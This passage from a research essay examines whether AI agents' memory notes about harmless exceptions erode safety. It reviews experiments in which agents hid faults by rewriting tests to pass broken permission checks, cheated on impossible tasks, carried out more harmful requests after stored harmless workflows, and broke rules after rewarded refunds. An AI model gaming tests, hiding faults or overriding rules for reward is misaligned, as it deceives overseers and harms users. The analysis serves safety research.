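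Erasing a note also does not undo what the agent did while it had the note. In one of the cases about broken safeguards, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights, including the right to delete data. Across five Claude models, agents with repair notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 episodes. In 30 of those, they rewrote the test so that it passes only if unknown users can delete data. If a programmer later corrects the permission check, that test will fail, and to an agent whose memory has been erased, the failure would seem to show that the correction is wrong.

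## Whether many notes do more harm than one

If exceptions build into a norm, as the pile-up view holds, an agent with fifteen notes should behave worse than an agent with one. On the lost-scope view, the problem is a note that has lost its conditions, so one such note should cause most of the harm. Several experiments vary the amount of stored experience, but they measure it in different ways, such as the number of sessions behind a single note, the number of entries the model reads, or the total length of the memory.

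Harm could grow in several ways as notes accumulate. Each note might make the agent slightly less safe. The agent might instead behave well until one particular note changes its behavior. Or the first few notes might do most of the harm, with later ones adding little. Only the first pattern, a gradual build-up, closely matches what Vaughan described at NASA.

### From one test repair to fifteen

The most direct evidence comes from the outdated software tests in Liang and colleagues' study. For each of 20 small functions, the version history showed that someone had changed the function's behavior on purpose, and the agent had to work out that the test was wrong. Each agent repaired 1, 5, 10 or 15 such tests in separate sessions and kept its own note throughout.

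The agent then faced the 50 broken safeguards, where the test was right. For example, one function should have kept certain records for 3,650 days but returned 0, which made new records eligible for deletion at once. The researchers scored each case by running the agent's final version of the test against the faulty function. If the test no longer caught the fault, they counted the fault as masked. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent masked the fault.

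| Model | No memory | 1 repair | 5 repairs | 10 repairs | 15 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

For both Sonnet models, the effect saturated early. A single repair accounted for nearly half of Sonnet 4.6's total rise and nearly two-thirds of Sonnet 5's, and Sonnet 5 barely changed after the fifth repair. One repair had no visible effect on Opus 4.7, but five had a very large effect. Its rate then leveled off, whereas the urn model predicts a further climb.

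Each figure covers 600 episodes but only six notes, so it is less precise than it looks. If a note either leads the model to mask faults or doesn't, two or three bad notes out of six could produce Opus 4.8's 41.2%, and a single bad note could produce its 17.8%. The drop between ten and fifteen repairs is therefore weak evidence that more experience made the model safer. Fable 5's low rates are also partly due to a safety classifier, which ended 39% of its sessions with ten-repair notes. Leaving those sessions out raises its rate from 5.3% to 8.7%, still far below the other models' rates.

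The transcripts help separate the effect of the number of repairs from the effect of the note's wording, because a transcript of ten sessions contains the same ten repairs as the note. With transcripts, Opus 4.7 masked 9.0% of faults and Opus 4.8 masked 1.0%, both below their rates without memory, and Sonnet 5's rate was also very low. Only Sonnet 4.6 did much worse with transcripts, at 44.7%. Fable 5's transcript results are not very informative, because the classifier ended about nine in ten of those sessions. For most of these models, then, the ten repairs did no harm until the agent turned them into a procedure.

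That favors the lost-scope view, but the number of sessions could still matter. An agent that has repaired one test may record a fact about one function. After five repairs, it has seen a pattern, and "update the test" starts to look like a general method. More sessions could therefore do harm by encouraging the agent to write a broader note.

Liang and colleagues used 348 tasks from ImpossibleBench, which an agent can pass only by cheating. They tested only notes from ten repairs, so the results can't show whether ten repairs are worse than one. The results do show that what agents learn from the notes can spread to these tasks. Without memory, the Sonnet and Opus models all cheated in 28% to 30% of runs. With notes, the rate rose slightly for Sonnet 4.6, by 16 percentage points for Sonnet 5, by 19 for Opus 4.7, and by 45 for Opus 4.8. Across the five models, the share of runs in which the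 agent edited the tests rose from 18% to 36%.

The models rank in almost the reverse of their order in the masking experiment. Sonnet 4.6 masked most of the broken safeguards but hardly cheated more on ImpossibleBench, and Opus 4.8 did the opposite. The number of notes a model can hold safely may therefore depend heavily on the task.

### Sudden changes that look gradual on average

A rising average doesn't establish that each agent got worse gradually. Suppose that every session has a 10% chance of producing an overbroad note, and that one such note is enough to make an agent unsafe. The chance that an agent has at least one after n sessions is

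P(n) = 1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

If an agent has a 10% chance of changing in each session, the chance that it has changed is 10% after one session, 41% after five, 65% after ten and 79% after fifteen. The average over many agents would rise smoothly, even though each agent changed in a single step. The 10% is invented, but any small probability gives a similar curve.

Someone who holds the lost-scope view can therefore accept that many notes are more dangerous than one, because each note adds another chance of harm. The pile-up view is the stronger claim that many notes together can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. To support it, an experiment has to show that individually harmless notes become harmful in combination, or that an agent's behavior worsens by small steps.

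### Storing more and reading more

Zhao and colleagues come closest to showing that harmless entries can combine to cause harm. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, 812 on working copies of websites and 269 in a simulated household. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests from three benchmarks: 100 web browser tasks from BrowserART, 657 cases from the web portion of Agent-SafetyBench, and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out, before and after the agent received workflows extracted from the harmless tasks.

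| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
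| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, though often by only a few points, and all seven models are now dated. Part of the rise also reflects agents becoming more competent more than becoming more willing to act unsafely. Three annotators examined cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, they judged that 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, were due mainly to entries that had taught the agent the right output format. Those agents had previously responded safely at least partly because they could not complete the task.

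The results so far compare agents that had some experience with agents that had none. To study quantity, Zhao and colleagues varied how many entries the agent retrieved for each task. In the household tests, agents that read seven or nine entries were consistently less safe than agents that read one or three, and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on web tasks. Every entry came from harmless work, and the researchers conclude that "quantity alone can induce degradation". Among these experiments, this result best supports the pile-up view.

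More entries also make the prompt longer, and models tend to handle long prompts less well. To check whether length explained the effect, the researchers removed the entries and lengthened the agent's general instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o carried out 37% of BrowserART's harmful tasks without memory, 51% with lessons it had gathered while working, and 38% with the lengthened instructions. The other four models tested also stayed within three percentage points of their no-memory rates on BrowserART with only the longer instructions. The entries' content therefore mattered much more than their length.

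However, GPT-4o wrote the check's extra text by adding details, clarifications and constraints to the instructions, and more constraints could make an agent more careful. In the household tests, two models were slightly safer with the longer instructions than at the start. Irrelevant text of the same length would have made a cleaner comparison. The check also used the usual three entries, so it doesn't separate the effect of content from that of length for seven or nine entries.

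In the online experiments, where agents kept adding lessons to the store as they worked, the attack success rate rose sharply at first and then leveled off above its starting point. Over more than 800 tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench went from about 52% to just over 55%, a difference of about 20 cases out of 657. The researchers describe this as compounding, but early saturation fits most of the curves better.

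The retrieval step could explain this, since these agents normally read three entries per task however many they had stored. Once the store held three entries that matched a task, further growth could change which ones the agent read but not how many. An agent like Claude Code loads its notes at the start of every session, so the amount it reads is limited only by the file's maximum length. Harm from accumulating notes is therefore more plausible in a plain notes file than in a large store with selective retrieval, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

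None of the entries in these experiments recorded that the agent had set a rule aside. The results show that accumulated harmless experience can make an agent more ready to act, but they do not show that repeated exceptions become a norm.

### The same questions at every stage

Measuring an agent over months is also difficult because its work changes along with its memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues illustrate this with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, covering January 2000 to August 2001. As the company headed for collapse, its emails became more numerous and more sensitive. Unsafe replies accumulated for an email agent with memory, but also for one without it. Someone who saw results only for the agent with memory might blame its memory for the effect of the changing emails.

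The researchers' solution is a trigger-probe method. They build the agent's memory from the first ℓ interactions, take a snapshot, and put a fixed set of test requests, the probes, to the agent. They do not save the agent's answers, so the test cannot alter the memory. They repeat this with longer and longer histories. The same model also answers every probe with no memory at all. A violation counts as memory-induced only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the researchers can trace the unsafe content to something the agent retrieved. If U(x, ℓ) is 1 when this happens on probe x and 0 otherwise, the rate for a set T of probes is

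q(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ U(x, ℓ)

with the sum running over all the probes in T. Because T never changes, a rise in q(ℓ) cannot come from harder requests.

They applied the method to office assistants at an invented medical practice and an invented university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions, and to Enron mailboxes. They compared eight memory designs, testing each with 40 probes after every 200 interactions. For most designs, the rate rose as the memory grew. Four designs that search widely through old material reached about 30% to 50% on the invented offices. A short-term memory that keeps only the latest items mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, but the trend and the order of the designs were the same.

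These rates are not estimates of everyday risk, because the probes came from requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Rates on randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose as the memory grew. The judge model was too strict: of 855 pairs of answers that a person reviewed, it had labeled 161 as memory-induced violations, and the person agreed with only 81 of those labels. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such false alarms raise the whole curve without creating an upward trend. That is less certain for one common error, in which the judge mistook a user's own data for someone else's. A fuller memory contains more of the user's data, so this error could become more frequent.

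Next, the researchers shuffled the history, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then completely. The upward trend mostly survived, although one design, which arranges memories in a tree, had much lower rates after the complete shuffle. The amount of material mattered more than its order. This is some evidence against a close parallel with NASA, where order was essential because each acceptance of damage became the standard for the next review.

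The kinds of mistake also suggest lost scope. In one, an assistant answered a diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's records. In another, it gave an old postal code although the current email contained a correction. A larger memory gives the agent more chances to retrieve a record that belongs elsewhere, as in the lottery example, but one such record can do harm without dozens of similar ones.

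Al-Tawaha and colleagues also associate summaries with higher risk, which would support the idea that tidying removes conditions, but their evidence is mixed. The long-term memory design returned only original text and was still among those whose rates rose most. Another of the four, based on Generative Agents, also returned mostly original text. The breadth of the search better explains the differences between designs.

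### More text around one unsafe note

The same team's experiment with file-based agents is more relevant to how memory affects a habit. Each of 20 probes involved a note that the agent had written for itself about a programming task, and following the note could expose a password or other credential. The researchers kept this note the same and surrounded it with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes about software work. They planted unique strings as credentials and searched for them in the agent's replies, its files and the log of its tool calls, so they needed no judge.

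The researchers tested four models on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, in seven combinations. The violation rate rose with the length of the memory in all seven. Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 10% (two of 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

In this experiment, one bad note did more harm when many harmless notes surrounded it. That fits the researchers' idea of context normalization, but also their other explanation, that safety instructions have less effect in a longer text. The experiment cannot separate the two because all the added notes were about software. A further test could add 20,000 tokens about gardening instead. If the effect were the same, length would be the cause, while an effect found only with the software notes would make the case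 for normalization much stronger.

Other experiments do not settle this. Liang and colleagues put descriptions of a user's unrelated interests, such as gardening, into the notes file before the agent learned that it could skip confirmation. With about 1,200 characters of description, unsafe-action rates changed by at most five percentage points in any comparison. In a separate test with about 2,300 characters, Sonnet 4.6's average rate fell from 80% to 53% because it wrote fewer standing rules. But even the longer description is far shorter than 20,000 tokens, and it was already in the file when the agent wrote its note. The longer instructions in Zhao and colleagues' check were also short compared with 20,000 tokens.

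### A sudden collapse after one refund

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest report of a single trigger. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversations between customers and a service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent saved each experience with the customer's feedback and retrieved relevant ones later. After every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed.

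A possible cause appears in the logs. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The researchers contrast this with models that changed their own weights through further training, whose safety declined steadily over 200 steps. An agent with a memory can change suddenly because one new entry may match many later requests.

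This is close to an exception note, since the agent departed from sound practice once and its memory recorded a success. But the evidence is one run with ten queries at each test, and the researchers identified the refund as the cause only by reading the logs. They could have tested this explanation by restarting the agent from round 50 without that refund. If it still collapsed, the many entries from the earlier 50 rounds might have contributed. The refund also received an explicit high rating, which a skipped dry run would not usually get.

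Shao and colleagues also report a large change in a coding agent, but give much less detail about how it developed. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and went through three rounds of fixing real software bugs, storing strategies as it went. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

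The strategies came from ordinary programming, so the result supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience can weaken refusals. It doesn't show whether the agent changed gradually, because the researchers only compared the agent before and after the three rounds. One strategy, such as "always deliver working code", could have caused the whole drop.

*History Anchors*, which did not test long-term memory, found that a few unsafe actions can be enough to make most of a model's later choices unsafe. Each model was instructed to stay consistent with its past behavior. Sonnet 4.6 made unsafe choices 44% of the time after one unsafe action and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 made them at most 3% of the time after one, 76% after two, and 96% after three. The rate rose more gradually for two Qwen models.

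The number of examples needed differed greatly between models given the same histories. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action without the instruction. A notes file might act as such an instruction if it presents old shortcuts as the way this project works, but may not if it only records them. Going from one precedent to four added little in the queues that Tian and colleagues studied, where the earlier decisions were correct.

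*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured whether agents describe a breach as normal, which is closer to what Vaughan meant by normalization. In one condition, another agent posted in the team's chat about its own cheating, and in the other it stayed silent. Among agents that went on to cheat, 13.7% justified this as normal or common practice after the post, compared with 3.4% without it. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning the team wrote special cases into its code to get past faulty tests.

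Some agents thus inferred a norm from a single message, without a series of exceptions. The effect was largest for DeepSeek's model, at 35.6% compared with 2.1%. However, the message came from another agent, and an agent may treat a colleague's report as evidence about the team but not treat its own note about one skipped check that way.

### The experiment nobody has published

No one seems to have published an experiment in which an agent filled its own memory with notes about harmless skipped checks and researchers then measured whether it skipped more checks. The results above all differ from that case in important ways, since the repairs were correct, the stored workflows recorded ordinary tasks, and the office assistants mostly mixed up information.

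The benchmark by Xie and colleagues comes closest to testing whether many notes do more harm than one, because it saves the agent's own responses over three rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave more unsafe responses over the rounds on tasks with tools, even without praise for shortcuts, and other models showed the same pattern. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses rose from 81.9% to 91.6%, Qwen3-32B's from 77.1% to 89.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 85.4% to 90.2%. But the memory contained misleading entries from the start, and the questions changed each round. Harder questions in later rounds could produce the same increase, a problem that fixed probes avoid.

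A better test could combine existing methods. In the dry-run example, researchers could give an agent 1, 10 or 50 notes about skipped rehearsals and then ask it to change a table of customer payments. In half of the memories, every note would say that the skipped rehearsal was for a change to a test table, and in the other half no note would mention this. Unrelated notes would keep all the memories the same length. If the pile-up view is right, the agent should skip more rehearsals as the number of notes grows, even when every note mentions the test table. If the lost-scope view is right, 50 notes that mention it should do little harm, and one note that omits it should do nearly as much harm as 50 that omit it.

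The researchers should also have the agent work through several hundred tasks while writing and tidying its own notes, and test regular snapshots of its memory with the same payment-table probes. They would need to plot each run separately, since an average could hide sudden changes. When the agent's behavior changed, they could return to the snapshot before the change, remove the newest note and run the agent again. If the change disappeared, they could put that note into an empty memory to see whether it caused the change by itself or only together with the earlier notes.

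## What a record of harmless exceptions proves

In the urn model, 18 harmless skips bring the agent to an even chance of skipping its next dry run. Whether they justify that much confidence depends heavily on how much damage a failure would do and on how closely the next change resembles the earlier ones.

### Eighteen clean skips

Suppose that skipping a dry run causes harm once in 200 times, counting only harm that the dry run would have prevented. The chance that 18 skips in a row cause no harm is

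(1 − 1/200)¹⁸ ≈ 0.91

A company with a hundred such agents should therefore expect about 91 of them to have clean records, whether or not skipping is a good idea.

Skipping the dry run is a bad idea if one skip in 200 causes harm that takes 400 hours to repair. A dry run takes 20 minutes, so the 18 skips save six hours, but the average loss from harm is 18 × 400/200 = 36 hours. Nine times out of ten, the agent's notes would record the six hours saved and no loss.

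In practice nobody knows the true rate, so one has to ask which rates fit the record. A common answer is the 95% upper bound, the harm rate p at which n clean skips in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 18 skips, p is about 15%. The record is fair evidence against harm rates above 15%, but very little evidence against lower rates.

For longer records, a shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same bound. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

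| Clean skips in a row | Chance of this record if 1 skip in 200 causes harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 91% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| 60 | 74% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 37% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3,600 | Almost zero | 0.08% | 0.08% |

Skipping saves time on average only if the expected loss, p × 400 hours, is less than the third of an hour that a dry run takes. That requires a harm rate below one in 1,200. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the harm rate falls that low only after about 3,600 harmless skips, which would take an agent almost three years at five skips every working day.

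This standard may be stricter than necessary, because developers usually know something about a check before anyone skips it. Suppose they consider two harm rates equally likely, one in 200 skips and one in 2,000. After 18 clean skips, the probability of the lower rate has risen only from 50% to 52%, since a clean record was very likely at either rate. The expected harm rate falls below one in 1,200 after about 560 clean skips, which is far fewer than 3,600 but still about 30 times as many as the agent has.

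### Cases that are not alike

All of these figures hold only if every skip carries the same risk and the outcomes are independent. If the agent ran one script 18 times on copies of the same table, its record is closer to one case than to 18. If 16 of the skips involved test tables and two involved tables with customers' data, only those two are direct evidence about the risk to customers' data, and the upper bound on that risk is 78%.

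The severity of harm also differs. If a spoiled test table takes an hour to restore, skipping the dry run saves time on average as long as fewer than one skip in three causes harm, and eight harmless skips are enough to bring the upper bound below that. Eighteen harmless skips on test tables are therefore ample evidence for "skip dry runs on test tables" but almost none for "dry runs are rarely needed". More skips on test tables would still reveal nothing about the payments table. The scope of a record therefore matters more as evidence than its length, even if a long record turns out to influence an agent more than a short one.

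### What the undamaged flights added

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Those flights differed in temperature, but even if they had all been alike, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster would have been about 12% per flight.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalyzed O-ring damage by temperature in a 1989 article. Cherry reprints its introduction in *'Challenger'* for statistics students at the University of Waterloo. The plot the managers discussed on the night before the Challenger launch had one point for each of the seven flights with damage to the case joints. The points formed a U. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had the most damage, flight 61-A, at 75°F, had the second most, and the flights between them had less. The participants concluded from this that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry asks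 whether they would have read the plot correctly if 61-A had come back with one damaged ring instead of two.

The people who drew the plot omitted the flights without damage because they thought those flights contributed no information about temperature. The full data show damaged case joints on all four flights below 65°F and on three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

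Clean outcomes can be very informative if the record also includes the bad ones and the conditions of each. NASA's plot left out the flights where nothing had gone wrong. An agent that notes its harmless skips but not its dry runs makes the opposite omission, because it leaves out the dry runs that caught a fault. Neither record can show what separates the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

### How people judge lucky outcomes

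People give too much weight to a single outcome even when they know the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts either way.

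Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understates the effect. In other experiments in the series, participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, did not have each person rate every version, and again found that outcomes affected ratings.

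Baron and Hershey don't claim that outcomes are worthless as evidence. Someone who draws a card from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about its share of red cards, but would learn nothing about that share from an ordinary deck. An agent that doesn't know how often dry runs catch faults is like someone drawing from the unknown deck. Each harmless skip should therefore shift its estimate slightly, but a note reading "skipped, no problem" doesn't show how small that shift should be.

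Near misses are even harder to learn from, because they look like successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss, where only chance prevented failure. Ratings were similar for the near miss and the success, but clearly different for the failure.

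In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data and gave only one group an extra paragraph describing a near miss. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members did not necessarily think failure had become less probable, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them. More statistics may therefore not correct the mistake, since people may make it even when they know the correct probability.

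Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or hurricane.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An article on PreventionWeb calls such near misses "resilient", because the escape makes the system look strong, and calls those that make it look weak "vulnerable". An agent could describe the same skipped dry run as resilient ("skipped, no problem") or vulnerable ("skipped, and it would have corrupted the table if anyone had been writing to it").

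The agent could write the second note only by investigating a change that went well, which it has little reason to do. People have the same difficulty, but their organizations can reduce it. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, in which staff recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety relative to goals such as efficiency.

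### Agents with a record of success

Language models can also overrate past success. Shao and colleagues, whose simulated service agent collapsed after one well-rated refund, tested the effect more systematically with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, they wrote a history of past actions and feedback, put it in the model's prompt and added a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply.

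GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025, each made an unsafe choice in more than 60% of the cases. The average across all seven models tested was 71.8%. Without the histories, no model made an unsafe choice, so the models must have been able to choose safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst despite its strong general abilities, and GPT-5 did best.

The result shows what happens when a record measures the wrong thing, but not how often agents accumulate such a record by themselves, because the researchers wrote the histories to favor the wrong action. High ratings for reassurance are good evidence that users like reassurance, but they are not evidence about how to treat injuries. Similarly, a note about a skipped dry run accurately records that skipping it saved 20 minutes, but does not measure the risk.

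Xie and colleagues include this kind of reasoning in their benchmark's list of 36 ways memory can mislead an agent, under the name "No Incident Implies Safe". In their example, a user who has left soup on the stove overnight mentions that the family has done so for decades without any problems, and the assistant approves of serving it. If the family had left out one pot a month for 20 years, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the chance of illness per pot at 3/240, or a little over 1%. That bound may be too low for this pot, because someone with a mild stomach ache may have blamed something else, and most of those earlier nights may have been cooler.

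Xie and colleagues found two patterns in the models' unsafe answers. In "normalized violations", a memory presents risky behavior as common and the agent then treats it as normal. For example, an agent might accept driving in the emergency lane during rush hour. In "success-only recall", the memory contains only the good outcomes of a risk, such as gains from highly leveraged investments, and the agent's advice becomes too optimistic. They give examples of both patterns but do not report how often each occurred.

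A comparison with memory switched off gives a better idea of how much the misleading records matter. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in the third and final round for the models the researchers also tested without memory.

| Type of task | Model | No memory | Memory | Memory and praise for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
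| Answering questions | Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.8% | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| Answering questions | Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 89.8% | 94.4% |
| Work with tools | Qwen3-Next-80B | 88.0% | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| Work with tools | Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 89.2% | 91.6% |

Memory made a large difference when the models answered questions, and praise for shortcuts made the difference larger. Memory made almost no difference when the models worked with tools, because they were already unsafe most of the time. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on the tool tasks rose from 78.3% in the first round to 89.2% in the third even without memory. Harder questions can therefore explain its similar rise with memory, without any effect from accumulated notes.

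All of these models are now dated, and the results support only the narrower claim that a one-sided record of success can override the answer a model would otherwise give.

### When breaking the rule pays

Shao and Xie and their colleagues supplied most or all of the record in their experiments. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) let agents build their own record by making choices and seeing the rewards. They wrote 16 situations, each with a rule and a profitable way to break it. In one, a baker may buy flour only from Store A, but Store B is cheaper. Each agent chose six times in a row, with its full history of choices and rewards in the prompt, and breaking the rule always earned a higher reward.

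The researchers used two small open models, each in its original form and in two versions they had trained to prefer following rules. One version learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the other from rewards for its own answers (GRPO). The table shows the share of test cases in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 64.1% | 73.4% |
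| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 18.8% | 35.9% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO | 7.8% | 15.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2% | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with DPO | 29.7% | 28.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 23.4% | 40.6% | 46.9% |

Training lowered the initial level of rule-breaking, but rule-breaking still increased over the six rounds in every version. In four of the six versions, more than half of the increase came in the second round, which fits the early saturation in other experiments better than a slow build-up.

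The test is also a fairly weak guide to skipped safety checks. The rules had no stated purpose, and breaking them never hurt anyone, so the agents had no harm to overlook. With 64 test cases per round, a change of three percentage points is only two cases. A later version of the paper drops this test.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to the dry-run example. An agent running on Qwen3-8B could solve math problems by writing code, which cost three units, or by reasoning directly, which cost one. It worked through one to four easy problems, where direct reasoning was usually enough, before facing hard ones. After one easy problem, it used code on 8% of the hard problems. After four, it used code on 2%, and its accuracy fell from 33% to 21%. The easy problems gave the agent a clean record on the wrong kind of case, much like the 18 skipped dry runs on test tables.

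But losing the tool cannot explain most of the drop in accuracy. In the version trained with GRPO, accuracy fell from 83% to 54% while code use fell from 8% to zero. Losing code could have changed the result on at most 8% of the problems, so at least 21 points of the 29-point drop must have another cause. Han and colleagues suggest that a run of simple problems also encourages shallow reasoning.

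### When a stored success is good evidence

Agents are right to trust some successes. A single observation was good evidence for the Reflexion agent's note that a lamp was on desk 1, because the lamp was either there or not and an error would have shown up within a few steps. When a check guards against rare faults, it takes many harmless exceptions to show that skipping it is safe, and those cases have to resemble the next one in whatever affects the risk.

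The harm must also be visible for a clean record to count as evidence. If people trace only half of the failures caused by skipping the dry run back to the skip, a clean record shows only that noticed harm is rare. The agent would then need about 7,200 clean skips instead of 3,600 to justify skipping. If nobody looks for such failures, no number of clean skips is enough.

Delay weakens a record in a similar way. Suppose a fault in a payments table is discovered only when the accounts close, up to 30 days later. An agent that makes five changes a day could then have up to 150 recent skips whose outcomes are still unknown. If it writes "no problem" as soon as a change goes through, the note shows only that the command ran without an error, not that the change was harmless.

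Dry runs provide better evidence than skips because each one shows immediately, and without damaging anything, whether the change would have gone wrong. Eighteen dry runs that found no fault would support skipping at least as well as 18 harmless skips. A company's logs may already contain such results, even if the agent never noted them. If those logs showed that dry runs on payments tables had caught two serious faults in 400 changes, that would be a far better guide to the next change than anything in the agent's notes.

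## Whether a person reading the notes would notice

Anyone with access to an agent's notes can read them. This is an advantage over NASA, where structural secrecy left senior reviewers dependent on the booster group's account of the O-rings. Agents write their notes in ordinary language, and the notes may be short. Claude Code loads at most 25 kilobytes of its notes into a session, which is about 4,000 words, or 20 minutes' reading. A colleague might remember that the table in the first dry-run note was only a test table, and could add that to the note or delete it. Because the same notes influence every later session, one correction could prevent many mistakes.

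Some results from Liang and colleagues support this view. A long description of the user's interests in its notes file led Sonnet 4.6 to write fewer standing rules, and it acted unsafely much less often. But when the notes still contained a standing rule, the model acted unsafely about as often as before, at rates of 78% in everyday scenarios and 82% in coding ones. Notes without such a rule must have led to unsafe actions much less often, so a reviewer who deleted every standing rule would have made this model safer.

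### How closely people read

A person can notice exception notes only by reading the agent's memory file. For *MemoSync*, researchers interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents, and 11 of them rarely looked at individual entries in the agent's memory. Ten typically checked it only after a result had gone wrong. One opened the list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. In a later week-long trial, another developer's file had passed 2,000 lines. Checking only after a bad result is an especially poor way to find exception notes, because the agent writes them when nothing bad has happened.

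The same team then had 132 people build two small web applications with a coding agent, in four sessions totaling about two hours. A third of them shared a plain text file of notes with the agent and looked at the memory an average of 8.7 times. Another third used MemoSync, which prompted them to approve each new entry and showed which entries the agent was using. They looked 70.3 times. After each session, participants judged how fully the agent remembered each item. The plain-file group scored 76.2% and the MemoSync group 93.6%. These scores probably overstate how well both groups knew the memory, since every item on the list really was in it and a participant who gave each one the top rating would have scored 100%. The scores also measure knowledge of what the memory contained, which is easier than predicting what the agent would do with it.

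People who read carefully can still miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser and describes its steps in plain language. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. In another task, participants and the agent tried to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

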